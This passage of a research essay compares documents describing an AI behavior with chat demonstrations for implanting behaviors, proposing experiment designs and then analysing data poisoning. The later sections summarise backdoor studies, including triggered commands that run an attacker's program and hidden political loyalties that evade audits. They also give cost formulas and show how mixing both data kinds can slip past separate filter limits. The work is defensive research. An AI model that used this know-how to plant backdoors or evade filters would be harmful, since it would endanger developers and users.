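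Better writing makes either kind of data look stronger. When Slocum and colleagues had a model criticize and revise their documents once, belief in the implanted facts increased, but a second round did not increase it further. The documents also worked better than the same number of tokens of plain exposition. Kutasov and colleagues found that demonstrations are just as sensitive to the quality of the writing when they left out the step that rewrote the assistant's advice. The same model should therefore write both kinds, with the same number of drafts and revisions. Equal effort does not guarantee equal quality, so it would also help to have a second model write part of the data and see whether the rate changes.

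The variety of the training data matters more on some tests than on others. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of distinct prompts used to generate them. This made little difference when they asked the model about the false fact directly, but a large difference when they tested whether it applied the fact elsewhere. Repetitive documents would therefore make the rate too high on distant tests and leave it about right on close ones. Repetitive demonstrations could have the opposite effect. The documents and demonstrations should cover the same number of distinct situations, and larger doses should add new items instead of copies.

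### How the model is trained

The usual order of training, with documents first and chats last, favors the demonstrations. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* introduced the documents before the ordinary instruction training in one version and near its end in another. In a third, the experimenters trained a separate copy of the model on the documents and added the resulting changes to the main model. But the demonstrations came last in every version. Measuring the bias also requires runs in the reverse order and runs that mix both kinds of data throughout.

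The ship experiment also used different training methods for the two kinds of data. Training on documents adjusted all of the model's weights (its internal numbers), while training on demonstrations used LoRA, which adjusts only a small set of added weights. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends about ten times the usual learning rate for LoRA, so the tenfold higher rate for demonstrations may have made the two methods more comparable.

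Even so, a standard learning rate may not suit a particular dataset. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), the accuracy of a model trained with LoRA ranged from 61.1% to 77.6% as the learning rate varied tenfold. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that training all the weights beat LoRA by 2.1 points when both used learning rates chosen in advance. A lower rate would have raised the validation score by 3.4 points for LoRA but by 0.2 for training all the weights.

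*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine proposed improvements. On one small model, all ten finished within 0.84 points of each other once each had its own best learning rate. Of the 64 earlier papers it examined, 46 had used a fixed learning rate. A fixed rate could also bias a comparison between descriptions and demonstrations toward whichever it suits better.

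The number of trainable weights also matters. Slocum and colleagues found that the smallest possible LoRA learned false facts much less well than a larger one in a single pass through 40,000 documents, though it did well after ten passes. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that whether LoRA matches full training depends on the size of the dataset and on LoRA's settings. A small LoRA might therefore limit learning from thousands of documents more than learning from a few hundred demonstrations, which would inflate the exchange rate.

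The control is to train the same weights on both kinds of data and choose the learning rate in a pilot. Changing the size of the LoRA afterwards can make that choice wrong, according to *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026). In a mixture, both kinds share one learning rate. If the pilots favor different rates, the experimenter should look for one that works nearly as well for each kind as its own best rate, and use it for every run.

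### The test and the model's prior knowledge

Demonstrations have an advantage when the test resembles them, so a close test gives a higher exchange rate than a distant one. Both rates are valid, but reporting only one would mislead. Lampinen and colleagues used a graded series of tests that can serve as a template. The easiest questions rephrased facts from training, and others reversed them or combined two of them. The hardest were about categories for which the model had learned only one fact.

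Suppose the metric assistant's demonstrations cover only distances. A test similar to the demonstrations would ask about new distances, a less similar one would ask about oven temperatures, and an even less similar one would have the assistant draft a recipe as an email. Asking the assistant which units it uses would favor the documents over the demonstrations, so the experimenter should report that test separately.

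When scores reach a test's ceiling, the measured exchange rate moves toward whatever ratio of doses the experimenter chose. The doses in AuditBench have this problem. The remedy is to use doses that produce weak, middling and strong effects, and a test hard enough to tell the strong ones apart.

The doses of demonstrations must also go well beyond the largest dose in any mixture. Nguyen and colleagues tested prompts with at most 64 demonstrations, which limited what they could measure. For one model, a very specific description was worth 17 extra demonstrations when the prompt already had 16. When the prompt had 32, they could report only that the description was worth more than 32. When it had 64, they could report only "more than 0", because they had tested no larger number.

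Prior knowledge probably lowers the exchange rate in most cases. A model that already knows the metric system only needs to learn from documents that the assistant uses it, but if the rule is unfamiliar, the model has to learn the rule too. Familiarity can also help a model recognize a rule from a few demonstrations, so the direction of the effect is uncertain.

Slocum and colleagues measured the prior plausibility of 24 false facts. On most of their measures of how well the documents worked, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer in a multiple-choice question explained about 60% of the variation. The model's own plausibility ratings predicted the results less well. For a behavior, the corresponding measure is the probability that the model gives to the desired answer before training.

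One way to remove prior knowledge is to invent the subject. Lampinen and colleagues replaced nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, but found that nonsense names can also make text harder for a model to use. In the ship experiment, the researchers instead set the prices so that models without documents would choose each of the two motives about equally often. An earlier version of the Charter left some cases undecided, and the models chose the cheapest crew in those cases, which made the motives harder to tell apart. A set of easy test cases would catch such gaps before the expensive runs begin.

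### Doses and mixtures

A better experiment could use several harmless behaviors that differ in how much there is to learn, such as the metric habit, an invented rule with several conditions, and a preference for repairing things over replacing them. For each behavior, a pilot would estimate how much of each kind of data produces half of that kind's maximum effect.

Suppose the half-effect doses for the metric habit are 2,048 descriptions and 128 demonstrations. The table gives doses for five series, each with a fixed ratio of descriptions to demonstrations. Strength is the total number of half-effect doses, so a strength of 2 in the "1 to 1" series means one half-effect dose of each kind. For mixtures, the table lists descriptions first.

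| Strength | Descriptions only | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Demonstrations only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 256 | 192 + 4 | 128 + 8 | 64 + 12 | 16 |
| 1/2 | 1,024 | 768 + 16 | 512 + 32 | 256 + 48 | 64 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 3,072 + 64 | 2,048 + 128 | 1,024 + 192 | 256 |
| 8 | 16,384 | 12,288 + 256 | 8,192 + 512 | 4,096 + 768 | 1,024 |

Each dose is four times the previous one, so four doses cover a 64-fold range. The series also make Loewe's rule easy to check when the two kinds of data have similar maximum effects. If the two kinds don't interact, every series should reach half the maximum effect at a strength of 1. If the "1 to 1" series reaches it at 0.6, the mixture needed only 60% of the data the rule predicts.

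Every run would contain 32,768 documents and 2,048 chats, twice the largest dose of each. Ordinary documents and chats on unrelated subjects would make up the difference. This keeps the amount of text, the number of updates and the practice in holding conversations the same in every run. A model trained on descriptions alone would also still learn the format of the test.

Keeping the total constant confounds the size of a dose with its share of the training data. In the series with descriptions only, the smallest dose makes up 0.8% of the documents and the largest 50%. A few extra runs with twice as much ordinary text would show whether the effect depends on the number of descriptions or on their share.

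### A grid or fixed ratios

An experimenter could instead test every combination of five doses of each kind, including zero. With three runs per combination, this grid takes 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 runs, including three on ordinary text alone. The five series take 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 runs, or 63 with the same three runs added.

Both designs test each kind of data alone at four doses, but the grid has 16 mixtures and the series have 12. In the grid, the experimenter also tests each part of every mixture alone at the dose used in that mixture, and so can apply Bliss's rule without fitting curves. The grid also includes very uneven mixtures, such as thousands of descriptions with a handful of demonstrations.

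The series are better suited to measuring exchange rates and testing Loewe's rule, because they have four doses at each ratio, enough to locate each mixture's half-effect strength. A grid with the same fourfold steps would have four doses at only one ratio and three or fewer at the others. The series therefore seem better for a first experiment, while a grid would suit a follow-up on an interaction whose rough location is known.

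The 63 runs would mix the two kinds of data throughout training. To test the effect of order, the experimenter could take one middling dose of each kind and train in two stages. With documents first, there are four combinations:

- descriptions, then demonstrations
- descriptions, then ordinary chats
- ordinary documents, then demonstrations
- ordinary documents, then ordinary chats

The reverse order adds another four. The runs with ordinary text are necessary because order can change the effect of each kind of data on its own. If training on descriptions first did worse than training on demonstrations first, the reason might be that the model forgets descriptions, not that the two kinds interact differently.

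Running each combination three times gives 87 runs. With documents of 800 tokens and chats of 500, each run uses about 27 million tokens, and the whole experiment uses about 2.4 billion per behavior. The largest midtraining run in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* alone used about 2 billion, so a group with similar compute could run this experiment, at least on a model that takes about as much compute per token to train.

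### Prompts and seeds

If a model shows a behavior in about half of its answers to 400 prompts, the standard error of that rate is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400), or 2.5 percentage points. This includes only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Another model trained on the same doses with a different seed might have a quite different rate, because the seed is the number that determines the random choices in training, including the order of the data and the starting values of the added weights.

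Variation between training seeds can cause more error than the choice of test prompts. In the ship experiment, the four runs of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma without documents had a standard deviation of 7.7 points. If seeds alone typically cause that much variation, a single run tested on 400 prompts has a standard error of about 8.1 points. Testing it on 10,000 prompts lowers this only to 7.7, while training three models and testing each on 400 prompts lowers it to 4.7.

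Single runs can lead to conclusions that further runs don't support. In *LoRA Enhanced Contrastive Learning with SAS Vision Transformers* (2026), which trained models on sonar images, single runs had suggested that LoRA matched full training only in larger models. With three seeds per condition, this dependence on size disappeared. But three seeds did not establish that the methods were equally good. For the smaller model, the difference was close to zero, with a margin of 0.151 either way, on a measure where the LoRA version scored 0.612.

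Three seeds would also be too few to detect most interactions from four conditions alone. The interaction is calculated from the averages for neither kind of data, each kind alone, and both together, so it combines the errors of all four. If each average has a standard error of 4.7 points, the interaction has a standard error of 9.4 points, and its 95% interval extends at least 18 points either way. An experiment can estimate the interaction more precisely by fitting a surface to all the doses together.

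Each new seed should also use a new selection of documents and demonstrations, because results at a dose of 16 demonstrations may depend heavily on which 16 are used. Within one seed, the smaller doses should be subsets of the larger ones, as they were in the Python 4 experiment, so that the curve shows the effect of adding data rather than replacing it.

### Fitting the surface

The two series with one kind of data each give the dose curves. From these, the experimenter can calculate A(E), the number of descriptions that reaches an effect E alone, and B(E), the number of demonstrations that does, and from their ratio the exchange rate. Adding one term to Loewe's equation describes the mixtures:

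a/A(E) + b/B(E) + α × √(ab / (A(E) × B(E))) = 1

Here a and b are the numbers of descriptions and demonstrations in the mixture. When α is zero, this is Loewe's rule. A positive α means the mixture reaches the effect with less data than the rule predicts, so it is superadditive. In the earlier invented example, where 1,000 descriptions and 100 demonstrations had the same effect as 4,000 descriptions or 200 demonstrations, the equation is 0.25 + 0.5 + 0.35α = 1, so α is about 0.7.

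The fit should allow each curve its own maximum and steepness. If the description curve levels off below the demonstration curve, α is undefined for effects above that level, and the experimenter can report only how many demonstrations the descriptions saved.

The fit should find the curves and the α that make the observed numbers of answers most probable, while allowing each run to deviate from the surface by a random amount. Without that allowance, it treats 1,200 answers from three models as if they came from 1,200 separately trained models, and the interval around α is far too narrow. For the same reason, an experimenter who estimates the interval by resampling should resample whole runs, not individual answers.

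Fitting a single α assumes the interaction is equally strong at every ratio, which was not true of Bliss's insecticides. Fitting a separate α for each of the three mixtures would test this assumption. The experimenter should also simulate the whole experiment with α set to zero, but with realistic differences between runs and with unequal maximums. If the fit often reports an interaction in the simulated data, a positive result in the real data is weak evidence of one.

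Before training, the experimenter should name the main test, the effects at which to report exchange rates, and the smallest α that would matter in practice. The fitted dose curves also give the predictions of Bliss's rule and of adding log-odds, so reporting whether the mixtures exceed those too requires no extra training runs. If the interval around α includes both zero and values large enough to matter, the experiment has not shown that the effects are additive, and the experimenter should run more seeds for the mixtures with the widest intervals.

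## Why estimates of an attacker's cost depend on the answer

To judge how much poisoned data its filters can safely miss, a developer needs to know how much is enough for poisoning to work. Nearly all the published amounts are for demonstrations. If descriptions can have the same effect, the amount of data an attacker needs depends on how many descriptions equal one demonstration, which kind of data survives filtering, and how later training affects each.

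### What the poisoning studies counted

Most of these studies plant a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular cue, called the trigger. Ordinary tests miss it because they don't contain the trigger. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch and poisoned 0.1% of the data. Three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the models became chatbots. The simplest attack, which makes a model produce gibberish, persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned.

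Percentages are a poor guide to attacks on large models, because larger models train on more text. Poisoning 0.1% of the 15.1 trillion tokens used to train the K2 Team's largest model would take about 15 billion tokens. Souly, Rando and colleagues therefore fixed the number of poisoned documents instead of the percentage in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). Each document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger (a short fixed string), then several hundred random tokens. They trained 72 models with up to 13 billion parameters on data that included 100, 250 or 500 of these documents, mixed in at random.

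The researchers then added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. A rise of 50 means the text is visibly degraded. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but the attack did not work with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Anthropic, which took part in the work, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behavior.

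Other counts come from fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German after a trigger. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained an agent to add a hidden, harmful action to its normal work once the date reached a chosen year. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained models with a hidden loyalty to one politician to encourage users to take extreme action only if the users' views would benefit that politician. For comparison, they also trained a model to reply to a fixed sentence with another fixed sentence.

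| Study | Behavior | Demonstrations used |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 250 worked, 100 did not |
| Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | German after a trigger | 50 to 90 |
| Lamerton and Roger | Fixed reply to a fixed sentence | 640 to 900 |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Hidden extra action | 750 to 1,000 |
| Lamerton and Roger | Hidden loyalty | A file of about 60,000 conversations |

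All of these are demonstrations. Even the gibberish documents, which contain no conversation, show the behavior without stating a rule. The file for the hidden loyalty also includes conversations in which the model refuses because the user has the wrong views or the politician is the wrong one. Training on it produced the loyal behavior in about 70% of test conversations. Lamerton and Roger report rates only for training of roughly this size, so a smaller file might have been enough for a weaker loyalty.

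### The one count of descriptions

Of these poisoning studies, only the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues counted descriptions. Their documents state that an agent runs a particular command when it encounters the trigger. That command would download and run the attacker's program. The two triggers were a rare string of characters and a kind of file path that could occur naturally. They counted an attack as successful on a test prompt if the agent produced the command at least once in 32 attempts.

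With 100 million poisoned tokens of either kind, about 0.1% of the corpus, the 4-billion-parameter model had these success rates after all its later training:

| Trigger | Descriptions | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.7% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Success in a single attempt was less common, at 50.9% for descriptions with the file path and 1.8% with the rare string.

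In five runs with only 250 descriptions, the attack never succeeded. Comparing this with the 250 demonstrations of gibberish doesn't show that demonstrations are stronger, because the behaviors differ and Souly and colleagues measured theirs without putting the models through chat training. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, 100 million tokens of demonstrations had almost no effect, so 250 demonstrations would very probably have failed too.

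The lower doses of descriptions suggest the opposite ranking. With the rare string, a model trained on 2,500 descriptions (about 500,000 tokens) produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, while the best of three models trained on 100 million tokens of demonstrations reached 0.1%. At face value, one token of description did at least as much as 200 tokens of demonstration. But the 1.4% represents only 14 prompts from a single training run.

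O'Brien and colleagues found the reverse in a midtraining experiment that aimed to confine bad behavior to a special mode. Documents with examples of the behavior consistently worked better than documents that only described it. But the corpus with examples was also larger, at 262 million tokens against 140 million, and the experiment differed from Hu and colleagues' in the behavior studied, the training stage and the purpose.

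### A cost formula

A simple estimate of an attacker's cost is

cost = items needed × cost per item / share of items that survive filtering

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack needs 250 demonstrations in the final training data, that every item costs one unit, and that 10% of demonstrations survive. The attacker has to produce 2,500 of them. If 80% of descriptions survive, the cost of using descriptions instead depends on the exchange rate:

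| Descriptions per demonstration | Descriptions needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,250 | about 1,560 |
| 8 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| 20 | 5,000 | 6,250 |

Descriptions survive eight times as often as demonstrations, so if both cost the same to produce, the break-even rate is 8 descriptions to one demonstration. If a description cost twice as much to produce as a demonstration, the break-even rate would fall to 4. Whenever the true rate was below break-even, descriptions would be the cheaper attack, and a defender who priced only demonstrations would overestimate the attacker's minimum cost.

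*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula without the unit cost and estimates the surviving share by simulation. About 5.5% of the simulated poisoned pages passed the filters of an open data pipeline, so getting 250 documents through would take about 4,500 items. If losses before filtering are included, only 0.13% of attempts would reach the training data, and the same 250 documents would take about 190,000 items. The larger number is the right one if the attacker pays for every attempt.

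The filters let through 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of pages with ordinary text in the same positions, so they were mostly discarding pages for reasons other than the poison.

The share of poison that survives also depends on its content. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In the tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two thirds of false claims about the world. Descriptions might survive as well as those claims did, unless the attack depends on an exact string that rewriting would change. None of these studies measured how much survives for matched descriptions and demonstrations of the same behavior, so the 80% and 10% above are guesses.

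### A fixed number or a share of the corpus

Unit prices might be wrong by a factor of two or three. A larger uncertainty is whether an attack needs a fixed number of descriptions or a fixed share of the corpus.

Suppose 2,000 descriptions of 500 tokens each are enough in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, where they make up 0.001% of the text. If an attacker needs a fixed number of descriptions, 2,000 are also enough in a corpus of 15.1 trillion tokens. If the attacker instead needs a fixed share of the corpus, the larger corpus requires 302,000. If only 80% of the planted descriptions end up in the larger corpus, the attacker has to plant 2,500 for a fixed number or about 377,500 for a fixed share.

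The evidence suggests that an attacker needs a fixed number of demonstrations rather than a fixed share of the training data. In the pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but the effect differed little. In fine-tuning, the 50 to 90 demonstrations of answering in German were enough whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the numbers of clean and poisoned examples separately in 161 runs. No backdoor took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data. Near that threshold, the outcome depended heavily on the training seed, and four runs with the same data ended with success rates between 23% and 99.7%.

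Lamerton and Roger extend this to a more complex behavior. They kept the model's exposure to poisoned conversations at about 48,000 and added benign ones, which lowered the poisoned share from 12.5% to 3.1%. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of test conversations at the three shares they tried, with no clear trend.

It is less certain that the number stays fixed at the scale of current models. The largest corpus in the experiments by Souly and colleagues had 260 billion tokens, and the K2 Team's was about 58 times as large. Descriptions may also follow a different rule, because a model has to learn their content as knowledge before it can act on it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) reports that a model's learning of facts from a data mixture can change abruptly when their share of the mixture reaches a threshold, and that the threshold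 depends on model size. Adding enough clean text to keep descriptions below such a threshold could protect a model from them, even if it does little against demonstrations.

The doses in the experiment by Hu and colleagues do not settle the matter. These are single runs with the rare string:

| Model and corpus | Descriptions | Share of corpus | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% |
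| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% |
| 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% |

Three models trained on the same 50,000 descriptions had success rates from 0.6% to 20.8%, so the number of descriptions alone doesn't predict the effect. The descriptions' share of the training data doesn't either, since the smallest model had the highest share and the weakest result. Variation between runs makes the comparison harder. Three other models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens with about 500,000 descriptions, had success rates of 0.3% to 9.4%. They received ten times as many descriptions as the model that reached 20.8%, and four times the share. Separating the effects of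 number and share would require several runs at each dose in corpora of different sizes, with the model held fixed.

### Why separate limits can be too lenient

Suppose a developer learns that 250 demonstrations or 2,000 descriptions are enough to plant a behavior. It sets its filters to let through at most 200 demonstrations and 1,600 descriptions, each 20% below its threshold. Under Loewe's rule, the combined dose is the sum of the two fractions, 200/250 + 1,600/2,000 = 1.6. An attacker who used both kinds could therefore exceed the needed dose by 60%, even without any interaction between them.

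If demonstrations and descriptions don't interact, the developer would have to keep each below half its threshold, or 125 demonstrations and 1,000 descriptions. If the mixture is superadditive, even those limits are too high. With an α of 2 in the equation for fitting mixtures, an attack would need only a quarter of each threshold, or about 63 demonstrations and 500 descriptions. At the survival rates above, the attacker would have to plant 1,250 items, half as many as with either kind alone.

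No poisoning experiment here measures α. O'Brien and colleagues trained one model on an equal mix of descriptions and demonstrations, but measuring α also requires dose curves for each kind alone. The result for one rule in the invented version of Python was superadditive, while the results for the choice of ship crews were close to additive. Until α is measured, a developer could set one combined limit, with a margin for interaction, rather than separate limits for each kind.

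Counting only planted data may also leave out part of the mixture, because an attacker's descriptions might change what a model learns from the developer's own harmless demonstrations, as the documents did in the ship experiment. The attacker would then need to plant only the descriptions, and anyone inspecting the fine-tuning data would find nothing wrong.

### What later training does to the dose

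The amount of training data that matters for safety is the amount needed for the behavior to remain in the finished model. Later training could increase that amount, or make any amount insufficient, and its effect may differ between descriptions and demonstrations.

In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning made the described backdoor more visible. With the file path, the success rate in the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 2.9% after pretraining to 55.9% after fine-tuning. They attribute the low initial rate to the model not having learned the chat format yet. Training on safety preferences and then by reinforcement learning lowered the rate only slightly, to 51.9%. Success with the file path also grew with model size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 92.7% in the largest.

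Graf and colleagues found a different pattern with short questions and answers that favored one company over another. The poison raised the preference for that company by 19 percentage points in a 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only 2.6 points of the increase remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models showed more of it. Ordinary fine-tuning might weaken a preference between two companies in many ways, while a rule about a rare trigger may survive because nothing in the clean data concerns it.

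Training aimed at the planted behavior is more effective. Souly and colleagues took models that switched to German after a trigger and trained them to answer German questions in English. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 nearly eliminated it in another model. A developer who doesn't know what behavior to look for can't write such examples, though general safety training may sometimes have the same effect.

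Clean training can also amplify a backdoor. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) planted backdoors with poisoned examples that made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data. The backdoors were almost never active before ordinary reinforcement learning, which could then strengthen them. A test just after fine-tuning would have suggested that there were too few poisoned examples to plant a backdoor.

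The exchange rate measured right after poisoning can differ from the rate in the finished model, because later training can weaken demonstrations and descriptions by different amounts. If 10 descriptions match one demonstration at first, but later training reduces the demonstrations' effect to that of a tenth as many and doesn't weaken the descriptions, the final rate is one to one. The break-even calculation should use the final rate.

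### Outsiders, insiders and midtraining

An outsider can only publish text and hope that a developer collects it. *AI Integrity* (2026) points out that such an attacker can't control whether the text survives filtering or influences the model as intended. An insider who can reach the fine-tuning data faces much less uncertainty. Close to 100% of the poison may survive if nobody reviews the data, and it enters late in training, in the same format as the conversations the model will have after release.

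An insider planting a simple backdoor may need only a few hundred demonstrations, so the exchange rate between descriptions and demonstrations matters little to them. In the ship experiment, 164 contrary demonstrations in the last stage of training outweighed a large corpus of documents. The rate matters more to outsiders, because their descriptions might survive both filtering and fine-tuning better than their demonstrations would.

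How many demonstrations a description can replace also matters more for hidden loyalties, because the behavior has to adapt to many situations and a single description can cover them all. Sheshadri and colleagues installed a hidden loyalty in chat models with either kind of data, but did not look for the smallest amount of each that would work. *AI Integrity* describes it as unclear whether an outsider could do this through pretraining, because a sophisticated loyalty may require more precise changes than such an indirect method allows.

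The large midtraining experiments do not fill this gap, because their doses, from tens of millions of tokens to a billion, are not estimates of what an attacker needs. The experimenters wanted strong and general effects, usually without a trigger, and had no reason to look for the smallest dose that worked, so their doses are too high in that respect. They may be too low in other respects. The developer chooses the documents, so none are lost to filters, and it concentrates them near the end of training, often repeats them, and may follow them with demonstrations that support them. An outsider's text would be scattered across pretraining and followed by data the outsider did not choose. Because these differences bias the estimate in opposite directions, no simple correction turns a midtraining dose into a poisoning dose.

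### What each answer would mean for filters and audits

If a few descriptions can replace a demonstration, a filter that searches for chat transcripts or strange strings will miss the easier attack, which uses descriptions. The developer would also have to look for claims about how AI systems behave, which appear in a great deal of legitimate news, fiction and research. Removing all such text might do more harm than the attack. The developer could instead group documents that make the same unusual claim and check where they come from. This is easier if it takes thousands of descriptions to replace a demonstration, because the attacker has to repeat the claim more often.

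How accurate a filter must be depends on how far an attacker can exceed the needed dose. If the attacker can supply ten times that dose, the filter has to remove more than 90% of what they supply. If they can supply a hundred times the dose, it has to remove more than 99%. Filter targets therefore need to be based on the lowest plausible dose, not the average one.

How well random sampling detects an attack depends on whether the attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the corpus. At 500 tokens per document, a corpus of 15.1 trillion tokens contains about 30 billion documents. If 2,000 poisoned descriptions are enough, a random sample of a million documents has about a 6% chance of containing any. If the attack requires 0.001% of the corpus, the same sample would contain about ten. A developer could therefore find many fixed-share attacks by reading samples,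 but would need to screen every document if a fixed number is enough.

Fine-tuning datasets are small enough to screen in full. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each of their mixtures were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When 3.1% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These are small samples, and the model might miss subtler poison, but one confirmed case is enough to start an investigation.

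If descriptions and demonstrations have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate effects, the people who screen pretraining data and those who review fine-tuning data need to compare their findings, because an amount that looks harmless at one stage may be harmful when combined with what got through at the other. If later training cancels an attack, developers who release models before that training don't get its protection. If later training can strengthen an attack, developers have to repeat their tests after every stage.

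Audits of the finished model may work better when it was trained on descriptions. Some of the models that Sheshadri and colleagues trained on documents confessed more readily and were easier to audit with tools that inspect a model's internal activity. The tools raised an automated auditor's success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made little difference for models trained on demonstrations. Lamerton and Roger, who used only demonstrations, found that questioning and similar methods never revealed a model's loyalty to a politician unless the auditor already knew which politician.

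It is uncertain whether this advantage would hold for text planted in pretraining. Hu and colleagues tested whether their models produced the harmful command, but not whether the models could state the rule behind it. A future experiment could easily test this too. If models poisoned with descriptions can usually state the rule, an auditor could search for it without knowing the trigger.

Some defenses work the same way against both kinds of poison. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages that anyone can add text to, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. Hu and colleagues recommend limiting what an agent is allowed to do and requiring a person to approve risky commands. A developer can adopt these measures before anyone has measured the exchange rate.
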